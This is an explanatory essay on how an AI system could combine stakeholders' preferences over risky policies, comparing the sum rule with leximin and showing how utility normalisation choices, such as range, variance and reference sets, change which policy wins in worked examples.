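# Leximin or the Sum of Utilities: Combining Stakeholders' Preferences When an AI System Chooses Among Risky Policies

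## What is being combined when an AI system chooses for many people under risk?

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several people's conflicting preferences into a single choice. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, developed around elections and economic welfare. AI researchers now use it because one AI system can affect many people who want different things, and the outcomes of its actions are often uncertain. Two prominent rules for combining preferences are the sum rule and leximin. The sum rule, which utilitarians favour, adds up everyone's utility (a number that represents what a person prefers) and picks the course of action with the largest total. Leximin picks the course of action under which the worst-off person does best, and breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off. Both rules require utilities on a common scale, which people's preferences alone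 do not provide.

A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences the aggregation rule takes as input. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone whom an AI system will affect, and note that developers who cannot ask all of them must find a smaller group to represent them. Their main case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare a model's answers, developers fit a reward model (a program that scores answers) to the comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The fitting step assumes one true reward behind all the comparisons. When raters disagree, it still merges their judgments, so developers are using an aggregation rule even if they never chose one. Conitzer and colleagues consider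 this way of merging judgments opaque or flawed.

Some researchers doubt that preferences are the right thing to combine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single utility number hides values a person may be unable to trade off against each other. They would align AI systems with norms that stakeholders negotiate for each system's role. This is a serious objection to using leximin or the sum of utilities, but it doesn't address how either rule behaves when someone uses it.

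### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the people concerned. A lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. A policy is a course of action open to the AI system or its developers, represented by a lottery over its possible outcomes. If a policy's result is certain, its lottery has one outcome with probability 1.

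In reinforcement learning, "policy" has a narrower sense, the rule by which a system selects its next action, but the same description fits. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats drafting a joint statement as a series of choices, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A system that selects its tokens partly at random produces a probability distribution over complete statements, which is a lottery. The paper values that lottery for each participant by their expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible statements, each multiplied by the statement's probability.

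To compare lotteries, we need to know how far apart the outcomes lie in a person's preferences, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one lottery offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, we can replace the 5 with 10, since the best outcome is still the best. The second average then rises to 5, and the second lottery looks better.

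### The standard gamble

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the usual solution in 1944. It measures the distance between outcomes by the risks a person would take to get from one to another. Suppose a person can have a middling outcome for certain, or a gamble that yields her best outcome with probability p and her worst with probability 1 − p. She will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and refuse it if p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, she finds the two options equally good. If the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, the middling outcome scores that value of p.

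The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, the gamble's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4.

Medical researchers use this procedure, the standard gamble, to find out how patients value states of health. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* (2025), an interviewer might offer a patient a choice between a guaranteed good result and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she took the gamble, the interviewer lowered the chance of the excellent result to 90%, and kept lowering it until she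 preferred the guaranteed result. The interviewers repeated this for seven intermediate outcomes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when such numbers exist. A person's preferences over lotteries must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
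- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then she also finds a gamble between B and some third thing at least as good as the same gamble with A in B's place.

All four hold if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

People's choices do not always satisfy Independence. In choices of a kind that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first choice gives the second, so this switch violates Independence, and no set of utilities yields both preferences. For someone who chooses this way, the utility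 an interviewer infers can depend on which gambles the interviewer offered.

Continuity matters more where a policy might end in disaster. It implies that a person would risk any outcome, however bad, for some gain if the probability were small enough. Many people deny that they would risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death. This example does not settle what people want from public decisions. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026), about 300 people in the UK were asked to choose between policies for a whole society, and some refused every gamble that involved deaths, down to odds of one in a million. Perhaps they would have accepted one in a billion. If they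 would accept no odds at all, they have no vNM utilities over those outcomes, and a rule that needs such utilities cannot represent their view accurately.

### What the number leaves open

Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 is a convention. We could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok must then get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. This replaces every utility u with 4u + 1 and leaves the traveller's ranking of lotteries unchanged, as would any other positive multiplier and any other constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and neither is the correct scale. Every such change preserves the ratios between distances, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. These ratios don't let us compare one person's step with another's.

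Machine learning researchers more often infer utilities from observed choices than from explicit gambles, but the zero point and scale of these utilities are also arbitrary. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model of choice in the field makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Adding a constant to all the person's utilities leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does doubling the utilities while halving β.

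A vNM utility also combines how much a person values each outcome with their attitude to risk, and the gamble cannot separate the two. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell the philosopher Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. Someone offers to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none, and he declines. A decision analyst concludes that he dislikes risk. The gambler answers that risk does not trouble him. A second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, so he would be risking a book he values for almost no gain. Another owner might value every copy equally and decline because she hates gambling. The single copy would get a high vNM utility in both cases.

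Some theorists answer that utility only records what a person would choose, so the reasons behind it do not matter. Stefánsson and Bradley object that anyone who uses utilities to recommend a policy must assume that they exist before the recommendation and independently of it. This objection applies with some force to an AI system choosing for other people. A cautious person's utility of 0.95 may reflect how good she finds the middle outcome or how much she dislikes taking chances, and the system cannot determine which from the number alone.

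### The sum rule, maximin and leximin

Suppose that all n stakeholders' utilities are on one scale, and that uᵢ(x) is the utility of policy x to stakeholder i.

The sum rule ranks policies by total utility, u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x), and chooses the highest. Dividing every total by n doesn't change the ranking, so maximising the average is the same rule. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses the average form. Its method learns from each stakeholder a vector of weights for the features of an outcome, scales the vectors to the same length, and averages them. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, so the policy that scores highest on the averaged weights also has the highest average utility.

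Maximin ranks policies by their lowest entry, the smallest of u₁(x), …, uₙ(x), and has no answer when two policies tie on it.

Leximin extends maximin. Let v₁(x) ≤ v₂(x) ≤ … ≤ vₙ(x) be the utilities under policy x, sorted from lowest to highest. The better of two policies is the one with the higher utility at the first place where their sorted lists differ, starting from the lowest. If the lists are identical, the policies are equally good.

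Three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, and three options are enough to pull the rules apart.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 18 | 1, 8, 9 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 4, 4, 9 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 4, 5, 6 |

The sum rule chooses P, with 18. Maximin rejects P because Ann gets only 1, but it cannot decide between Q and R because the lowest entry is 4 in both. Leximin then compares the second-lowest entries and chooses R, which has 5 to Q's 4. It never reaches the third entry, so Cal's 9 under Q does not affect the choice. Because the entries are sorted, leximin also ignores who is worst off, whether Ann and Ben under Q or Cal under R.

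### Ten stakeholders and three policies

Suppose an AI developer is deciding how quickly to deploy a powerful new system. The possible outcomes are disaster (D), slow progress (S) and great gain (G), and the developer can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Chance of D | Chance of S | Chance of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staged | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Fast | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

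Ten stakeholders all accept these probabilities and rank great gain (G) above slow progress (S) and S above disaster (D), but they disagree about how good S is. Nine are cautious and consider S as good as a gamble with a 0.99 chance of G and a 0.01 chance of D. The tenth urgently needs the gain, like a patient whose illness slow progress will not cure in time, and considers S only as good as a gamble with a 0.3 chance of G and a 0.7 chance of D.

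These numbers are invented, but a gap of that size between people is plausible. In one of Cooper and colleagues' personal gambles, participants imagined a life with serious mental and physical health problems and chose between keeping it and taking a treatment that would bring either a better life or death. With death at 0 and the better life at 1, the paper's figures convert to a median utility of about 0.69 for the life with health problems, and the middle half of participants ranged from about 0.29 to 0.97. The procedure could not record a utility below about 0.29, because it never offered a risk of death above one in two.

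Each stakeholder's utility is set to 0 for D and 1 for G, so a policy's expected utility for a stakeholder is the chance of G plus the chance of S times that stakeholder's utility for S. Staged has an expected utility of 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.99 = 0.9742 for a cautious stakeholder and 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.574 for the tenth stakeholder.

| | Hold | Staged | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine cautious stakeholders | 0.99 | 0.9742 | 0.90 |
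| The tenth stakeholder | 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.90 |

The cautious nine and the tenth rank the policies in opposite orders because they require different odds before they will trade slow progress (S) for a gamble between great gain (G) and D. The nine require at least a 99% chance of G, while the tenth accepts anything above 30%. Moving from Hold to Staged takes 0.42 of the probability from S and puts 0.40 on G and 0.02 on D, which amounts to trading slow progress for a gamble with a 95% chance of G. Moving from Staged to Fast trades the remaining 0.58 for a gamble with an 86% chance of G. The nine refuse both gambles and the tenth accepts both, so the nine rank Hold first, then Staged, then Fast, and the tenth ranks them in the reverse order.

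## How are different people's utilities put on one scale?

In the table of expected utilities, all ten stakeholders have a utility of 0 for disaster and 1 for great gain, though their preferences do not require this scale. If we multiplied the tenth stakeholder's utilities by 20, they would represent that person's preferences equally well, but the sum rule would rank the three policies exactly as that person does. To prevent this, we need a normalisation, a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each person's utility so that we can combine different people's numbers.

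### Gains and levels

The sum rule requires comparing people's gains and losses. It ranks one policy above another when the winners gain more in total than the losers lose, regardless of how well off anyone was to begin with. Leximin requires comparing people's levels of utility to identify who is worst off.

Ann, Ben and Cal had utilities of 1, 9 and 8 under option P, 4, 4 and 9 under Q, and 6, 5 and 4 under R. The sum rule chose P and leximin chose R. If we add 10 to all of Ann's utilities, every total rises by 10, so the sum rule still chooses P. Leximin switches to P, because Ann is no longer the worst off under any option and P's lowest utility is now 8, against 4 for Q and R. If we instead replace all nine original numbers with their square roots, their order stays the same, so leximin still chooses R. But the gaps between the higher numbers shrink, and the sum rule switches to Q, which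 now totals 7.00 to P's 6.83.

The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers stated these requirements exactly in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), using a framework that Amartya Sen had developed. They asked which ways of replacing everyone's utilities u with new utilities v leave a rule's ranking unchanged.

| Rewriting | What it preserves | Rule whose ranking survives |
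|---|---|---|
| vᵢ(x) = aᵢ + b·uᵢ(x), with one positive b for everyone | Comparisons of gains between people | Sum |
| vᵢ(x) = φ(uᵢ(x)), with one increasing function φ for everyone | Comparisons of levels between people | Leximin |
| vᵢ(x) = aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ(x), with a separate positive bᵢ for each person | Each person's own preferences over lotteries | Neither |

Preferences over lotteries leave us in the last row. This is a serious problem because of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, as d'Aspremont and Gevers restate it. Suppose a collective ranking must stay the same under every rewriting in the last row, must respect the Pareto principle (if everyone prefers one policy to another, so should the collective ranking), and must rank any two options by people's utilities for those two options alone. The ranking then always follows a single person's preferences. To avoid such a dictator, we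 have to give up at least one of these conditions. The normalisations below give up the last one, because they use a person's utilities for other outcomes to set that person's zero and unit.

A person's preferences determine her utilities relative to one another, but not how much her gain should count against someone else's. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021), every rule that meets a strengthened Pareto condition amounts to giving each person's preferences a positive weight, and the usual 0-to-1 scale is only one way to choose the weights.

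MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe several reasons someone might have for normalising. They mainly discuss uncertainty about which moral theory is right, but the same reasons apply to people's utilities. One might believe that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them. One might instead accept that some people have far stronger preferences, but equalise the scales because it seems unfair for those people to dominate. Or one might think that no true comparison exists, but that people who disagree still need a scale on which to reach a fair agreement. These are all ethical or philosophical positions, which nobody could establish by studying choices between lotteries.

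Leaving the numbers as people report them isn't neutral either. As Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, the sum rule then favours whoever has the largest numbers, and a rule that maximises the lowest utility favours whoever has the smallest.

### Range normalisation

Range normalisation gives each person 0 for the worst item in a reference set and 1 for the best. If minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest utilities in that set, the normalised utility of x is

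uᵢ*(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The sum rule applied to these numbers is called relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens derived from axioms in 1999. Leximin applied to them is called relative leximin, or relative egalitarianism.

This scale gives more weight to people with small stakes than adding up money does. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, imagine a seller who can charge students and adults different prices. The students then get a surplus of $10,000 (the value to them of what they buy, less what they pay) and the adults get $61,250. If the law requires a single price, the students' surplus falls to $2,500 and the adults' rises to $80,000, which raises the total from $71,250 to $82,500. On a scale where 0 is no surplus and 1 is the surplus at a price of zero, however, the students' score falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while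 the adults' rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33. Relative utilitarianism therefore ranks separate prices higher if the two groups are the same size, and a single price higher if students make up less than about 29% of the population.

The scale also favors people who sort outcomes into only good and bad. Suppose the reference set contains ten outcomes. Dana finds five equally good (1) and five equally bad (0). Eli finds one wonderful (1), one dreadful (0) and the other eight middling (0.5). The choice is between X, which is wonderful for Eli and bad for Dana, and Y, which is middling for Eli and good for Dana. X totals 1 and Y totals 1.5, so Dana gets the outcome she prefers. Any choice that matters to Dana changes her utility by 1, while Eli's changes by at most 0.5 unless the choice is between his wonderful and dreadful outcomes.

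### Variance normalisation and unit length

Variance normalisation gives everyone the same spread of utilities instead of the same range. Let mᵢ be person i's average utility over the reference set, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from mᵢ. Then

uᵢ*(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / σᵢ.

Dana's standard deviation is 0.5, so her step from a bad outcome to a good one becomes 1/0.5 = 2. Eli's is about 0.224, so his step from a middling outcome to the wonderful one becomes 0.5/0.224, or about 2.2. His gain from X now outweighs her loss, so X has the higher sum. The method favours people who are nearly indifferent between most outcomes and care a lot about a few. MacAskill and colleagues prefer it to range normalisation partly for this reason.

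Unlike range normalisation, an average requires a weight for each outcome. If we weight all outcomes equally, the result depends on how finely we list them. Suppose someone splits Eli's dreadful outcome into three variants that are equally dreadful for him and that Dana also values equally. With twelve outcomes, Eli's step shrinks to about 1.8 and Dana's stays close to 2, so the sum rule chooses Y again. MacAskill and colleagues would take the weights from a decision-maker's prior probabilities over options. When the utilities belong to different people, the same weights have to be used for everyone.

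Sen proposed another scale in 1970, to show that range normalisation has no special claim to fairness. It gives the worst alternative 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. Aziz reports that computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods often assume utilities that add up to 1. If one person finds nine outcomes equally good and the tenth terrible, and another finds nine equally bad and the tenth wonderful, the step from worst to best on Sen's scale is 1/9 for the first person and 1 for the second. MacAskill and colleagues reject the scale because such preferences are mirror images and should count equally. The nine cautious stakeholders, who find slow progress almost as good as great gain, resemble the first person, who loses influence on this scale.

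Some researchers treat a person's utilities as a vector, a list of numbers with a direction and a length. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) treats all vectors that represent the same preferences as a single point. A normalisation picks one vector to represent each point, and an obvious choice is a vector of length 1. If we first subtract each person's average utility from their utilities, the vector's length is their standard deviation multiplied by √n, where n is the number of outcomes. Since √n is the same for everyone, adding unit-length vectors ranks policies exactly as variance normalisation with equal weights does.

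The equivalence fails if the vector lists something other than utilities. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* scales the weights that a stakeholder gives to features of an outcome, so that the weights either sum to 1 or form a vector of length 1. It treats the two scalings as equivalent because both represent the same preferences. That is correct for one stakeholder, but when we add several stakeholders' utilities, the choice of scaling affects how much each one counts. Someone who cares about only one feature gives it a weight of 1 on both scales. Someone who cares equally about four features gives each a weight of 0.25 on the sum-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the unit-length scale. The unit-length scale therefore doubles the second person's influence relative to the first person's.

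Variance normalisation raises a further problem for leximin, which needs a common zero for everyone's utilities. Under the sum rule, subtracting each person's average mᵢ is optional, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. Using the average as the zero for leximin assumes that a chronically ill person and a healthy one are equally well off when each gets their own average outcome.

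### Scaling at a poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, fix both the zero and the unit at a point that means something in people's lives. They consider a single good, consumption, and a poverty line z. Every person's utility has the same level at z and the same slope there, which measures how much a little more consumption is worth. If we set the level at 0 and the slope at 1, the formula is

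uᵢ*(c) = (uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(z)) / uᵢ′(z),

where c is consumption and uᵢ′(z) is the slope of person i's original utility at the poverty line.

Suppose that the poverty line z is 1, that Fay's utility from consumption c is ln c, and that Gus, who is more averse to risk, has utility 1 − 1/c. At the poverty line, both have utility 0 and marginal utility 1. At half that consumption, marginal utility is 2 for Fay and 4 for Gus. At twice the poverty line, it is 0.5 for Fay and 0.25 for Gus. When they consume the same amount, the sum rule therefore gives priority to Gus below the line and to Fay above it. It also gives anyone below the line priority over anyone above it. Gus has lower utility than Fay at every level of consumption except z, so leximin would count him as worse off when both consume the same amount. For example, his utility is −1 and hers is −0.69 at half the poverty line, and his is 0.5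 and hers is 0.69 at twice the line.

Fleurbaey and Zuber think a scale should treat risk aversion this way, and object that the 0-to-1 scale does the opposite. If everyone scores 0 at the lowest consumption and 1 at the highest, a more risk-averse person has a higher utility at every point in between. The scale counts that person as better off, although people tend to think of risk aversion as a burden. Which of two people gains more from extra consumption also depends on the exact shapes of their utility curves, with no consistent pattern. Setting 1 at the poverty line instead of the highest consumption doesn't solve the problem, because a very risk-averse person just below the line can then have a weaker claim to help than a less risk-averse person just above it.

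The same objection applies to the ten stakeholders' utilities. The cautious nine have a utility of 0.99 for slow progress and the tenth has 0.3, so on this scale the nine are far better off than the tenth under slow progress, even if they differ only in their dislike of gambling. But the poverty-line method would be hard to apply here. Disaster, slow progress and great gain are not amounts of one good, so a developer would first have to find a benchmark that means the same thing to everyone.

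### Which outcomes set the scale

Range and variance normalisation both depend on which outcomes are in the reference set. This set can include only the menu, meaning the alternatives actually available, or everything that could conceivably be on a menu.

Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce to show how much this can matter. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and is cured under y but dies a long and terrifying death under x. If the reference set contains only x and y, each of the four healthy children scores 1 for x and 0 for y, and the sick child scores 0 for x and 1 for y. A planner who adds these scores chooses x by 4 to 1.

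We can now add four alternatives that are not on offer. In each, a different one of the four healthy children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. The bottom of each healthy child's scale is now that child's own death, so losing one toy might lower the child's score only from 1 to 0.999. The sick child still scores 0 for x and close to 1 for y. The totals become 4 for x and nearly 5 for y.

With only two items in the reference set, range normalisation removes every difference in the strength of people's preferences. Anyone who prefers one item scores it 1 and the other 0, so adding the scores is the same as counting votes. Relative leximin also amounts to counting votes, because both options' sorted scores start with zeros and the option with fewer zeros wins. It would therefore also choose x and let the child die.

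Majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle. If three people rank three options as A, B, C, as B, C, A and as C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. MacAskill and colleagues show that range, variance and similar methods produce such cycles if we reset the scale for each menu of options. They count this against menu-based scales, though not decisively, and give more weight to the fact that such scales cannot represent a decision as more important to one party than to another. They admit that a wider reference set is much harder to use, because we have to know roughly where each option falls among everything that might have been possible.

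Peitler and Schlag, in a draft of April 2024 that reached a preprint archive in September 2026, derive both reference sets from axioms. They begin with five conditions on how a planner ranks the lotteries over a menu:

- Rationality: the planner's ranking meets the conditions for vNM utilities.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does the planner, and if someone also strictly prefers x, the planner strictly prefers it too.
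- Anonymity: exchanging preferences among the people changes nothing.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: people's preferences about alternatives outside the menu do not affect the ranking.
- Menu independence: removing an alternative from the menu does not affect the ranking of the rest.

No rule meets all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one at a time, using a concept they call comparability. An alternative is comparable to a set if, for each person, some lottery over the set is exactly as good as that alternative. The alternative then lies within everyone's existing range of utilities.

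Their first theorem weakens menu independence so that it applies only when the alternatives removed are comparable to those that remain. With the other four conditions, this leaves only menu-contingent utilitarianism, in which the planner normalises each person's utilities over the menu S and maximises Σᵢ uᵢ^S(x). Their second theorem restores menu independence and weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that the planner must ignore preferences about outside alternatives only when those alternatives are comparable to the rest. This leaves only setting-contingent utilitarianism, in which the planner normalises over the set A of all possible alternatives and maximises Σᵢ uᵢ^A(x). Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, or 24 for ten stakeholders. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules satisfy the same conditions.

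The theorems do not establish which condition to weaken. The kindergarten example is a strong case for letting outside alternatives count. Peitler and Schlag support letting the menu count by citing Sen's example of a diner who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. That example shows that the menu can matter to a choice, but it gives no reason to let the menu set the scale for valuing a child's life.

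When a person's utility scale depends on other alternatives, the collective ranking of two alternatives can reverse even though nobody's ranking of those two has changed. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example with two people and three alternatives, A, B and C. The first person's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the second person's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so A beats B by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for B rises to 1/2, B beats A by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank A and B as before. Anyone who wants strength of preference to count should accept this reversal, because the first person now loses less if B is chosen instead of A.

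Adding an option that is terrible for everyone can stretch people's scales by different amounts and reverse the ranking of the other options. Arrow called the 0-to-1 sum "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, according to Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. They avoid the problem by measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the lotteries that we cannot improve for one person without making another worse off. Among disaster, slow progress and great gain, the frontier contains only great gain, because all ten stakeholders rank it first. A single option gives no range to measure, so their method would have to start from the three policies instead.

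In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) restricts the reference set to alternatives that are both feasible and ethically acceptable, and suggests "lawful" as an approximation of "ethically acceptable". This restriction matters especially for leximin. If the reference set includes an outrageous privilege that one stakeholder longs for, every acceptable policy gets a low score from him, and leximin gives him priority as though he were deprived.

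But the restriction conflicts with the kindergarten example. The four added alternatives, in which a healthy child dies, are neither feasible nor acceptable. Without them, the scale ranks one more toy for each healthy child above the sick child's life. Sprumont could answer that x is unacceptable too, which would exclude it before the utilities are normalised. The result would then depend on the judgement about what is acceptable, and he does call the definition of the set "a fundamental ethical issue".

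Even an acceptable new alternative can change the ranking of the old ones. Sprumont describes two people with opposite preferences between a and b, so by symmetry society should be indifferent. Then a third alternative, c, becomes acceptable, and one person ranks the three a, b, c while the other ranks them c, b, a. Option a still gives them utilities of 1 and 0, but b now gives both something above 0, so relative leximin prefers b. Relative utilitarianism agrees only if b's two utilities add up to more than 1. Sprumont welcomes the change because b has become a compromise. He requires the ranking to stay the same when a new alternative falls within everyone's existing range of utilities, but he defends this requirement as convenient and sees no compelling ethical reason for it.

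Whoever chooses the reference set therefore has considerable power. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could choose the set freely for each decision might justify almost anything.

### Stakeholders who are indifferent to everything

If a stakeholder finds every item in the reference set equally good, the formulas for range and variance normalisation divide by zero. Peitler and Schlag give such a person 0 for everything, Sprumont gives 1 for everything, and Gonczarowski and Segev leave out cases in which someone is indifferent along the whole Pareto frontier. The choice of score doesn't affect the sum rule, because it adds the same amount to every total, or leximin, because inserting the same entry into two sorted lists never changes which one ranks higher. It can affect maximin. A score of 1 causes no problem, but if the indifferent person scores 0 everywhere, every policy's lowest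 entry is 0 and maximin cannot choose between them.

Someone who cares only slightly is a harder case. She has no influence while she is indifferent among all the options on the menu, but once she prefers one even slightly, a menu-based scale stretches that difference to a full point. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over $1. Range normalisation over those gambles treats the dollar as equally important to both.

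### Does range normalisation give everyone an equal say?

Defenders of range normalisation can reply that it is meant to give people an equal say, by putting everyone on the same 0-to-1 scale, and not to measure how much they care. Aziz reports a similar argument for scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1, which in effect gives each voter one vote to spread over the alternatives. The defenders are partly right. No stakeholder can move a policy's total by more than one point, so nobody can outweigh many others by claiming enormous stakes.

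MacAskill and colleagues test the idea on Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. On the absolutist scale, lying lowers the value from 1 to 0. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, so saving a few lives raises the value by only a tiny fraction of that range. Her 1% confidence in the absolutist theory is therefore enough to rule out lying, and 0.000001% would be too. The same arithmetic would let one absolutist overrule 99 utilitarians in a group of a hundred stakeholders.

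Taking each person's range over this decision alone would give the 99 more weight, because saving the family would then be worth a full point to each of them. But on that scale, four children's toys also outweigh a fifth child's life. A wide reference set gives too much influence to people who rate nearly every outcome at the top or bottom of the scale, and a narrow one gives too much to people with little at stake.

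"Equal say" can also be defined in more than one way. MacAskill and colleagues first measure a party's say by the distance between its utilities and complete indifference. Range normalisation equalises this distance if it is defined as the largest single deviation, and variance normalisation equalises it if it is the ordinary straight-line distance. They then measure say by voting power. Equalising each party's expected gain from a little extra weight again leads to variance normalisation, while equalising only the chance of being decisive leads to another scale, based on the average difference between two options. They tentatively recommend variance normalisation because both approaches can support it. A collaborator on this work was less satisfied with the search for a principled scale, and wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

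People can also increase their influence by misreporting their preferences. If Eli claims that the eight middling outcomes are as bad as the dreadful one, his reported gain from X over Y rises from 0.5 to 1 on the range scale, which makes the two totals equal. Variance normalisation doesn't prevent this, as his reported gain still rises from about 2.2 to 3.3. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and avoids a dictator is immune to lying.

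## Whose preferences win under each combination of scale and rule?

We apply both rules to the ten stakeholders, using range normalisation over two reference sets. If the set contains the three outcomes, disaster (D) scores 0 and great gain (G) scores 1 for everyone, so the expected utilities worked out earlier stay the same. If it contains the three policies, each person's favourite policy scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. A cautious stakeholder's expected utilities run from 0.90 for Fast to 0.99 for Hold, so Staged scores (0.9742 − 0.90) / (0.99 − 0.90) = 0.824. For the tenth stakeholder, Staged scores (0.574 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.457.

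| Scale set by | | Hold | Staged | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Each cautious stakeholder | 0.99 | 0.974 | 0.90 |
| Outcomes | The tenth stakeholder | 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.90 |
| Outcomes | Total (sum rule) | 9.21 | **9.34** | 9.00 |
| Outcomes | Lowest score (leximin) | 0.30 | 0.574 | **0.90** |
| Policies | Each cautious stakeholder | 1 | 0.824 | 0 |
| Policies | The tenth stakeholder | 0 | 0.457 | 1 |
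| Policies | Total (sum rule) | **9.00** | 7.88 | 1.00 |
| Policies | Lowest score (leximin) | 0 | **0.457** | 0 |

Bold type marks the policy each rule picks. The preferences and probabilities are the same throughout the table, yet each policy comes first at least once. On the outcome scale, leximin picks Fast, which nine of the ten people rank last. On the policy scale, the sum rule picks Hold, which the tenth person ranks last.

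### Influence under the sum rule

Under the sum rule, a person's influence on the choice between two policies is the difference between that person's scores for them. On the outcome scale, moving from Hold to Fast raises the tenth stakeholder's score by 0.60 and lowers each cautious stakeholder's by 0.09, so the tenth would outweigh six cautious people but not seven. There are nine, and they lose 0.81 in total, so Hold has a higher sum than Fast. Staged has a higher sum than either. Moving from Hold to Staged lowers the nine's combined score by 0.142 and raises the tenth's score by 0.274, while moving from Staged to Fast lowers the nine's combined score by 0.668 and raises the tenth's by 0.326.

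Cautious people would give up slow progress (S) only if the chance of disaster were 1% or less, yet they lose only 0.09 when the policy moves from Hold to Fast, which carries a 10% chance. The loss is small because everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes. A gamble between those two therefore has the same score for everyone, equal to the chance of G, so Fast scores 0.90 for everyone. Hold scores 0.99 for a cautious person because she considers it as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster.

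Greater caution would barely increase this loss. Someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster assigns slow progress a utility of 0.999999, and loses just under 0.10 when the policy changes from Hold to Fast. In general, if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, nobody's loss from a gamble between them can exceed the gamble's chance of the worst one, however much they dread that outcome.

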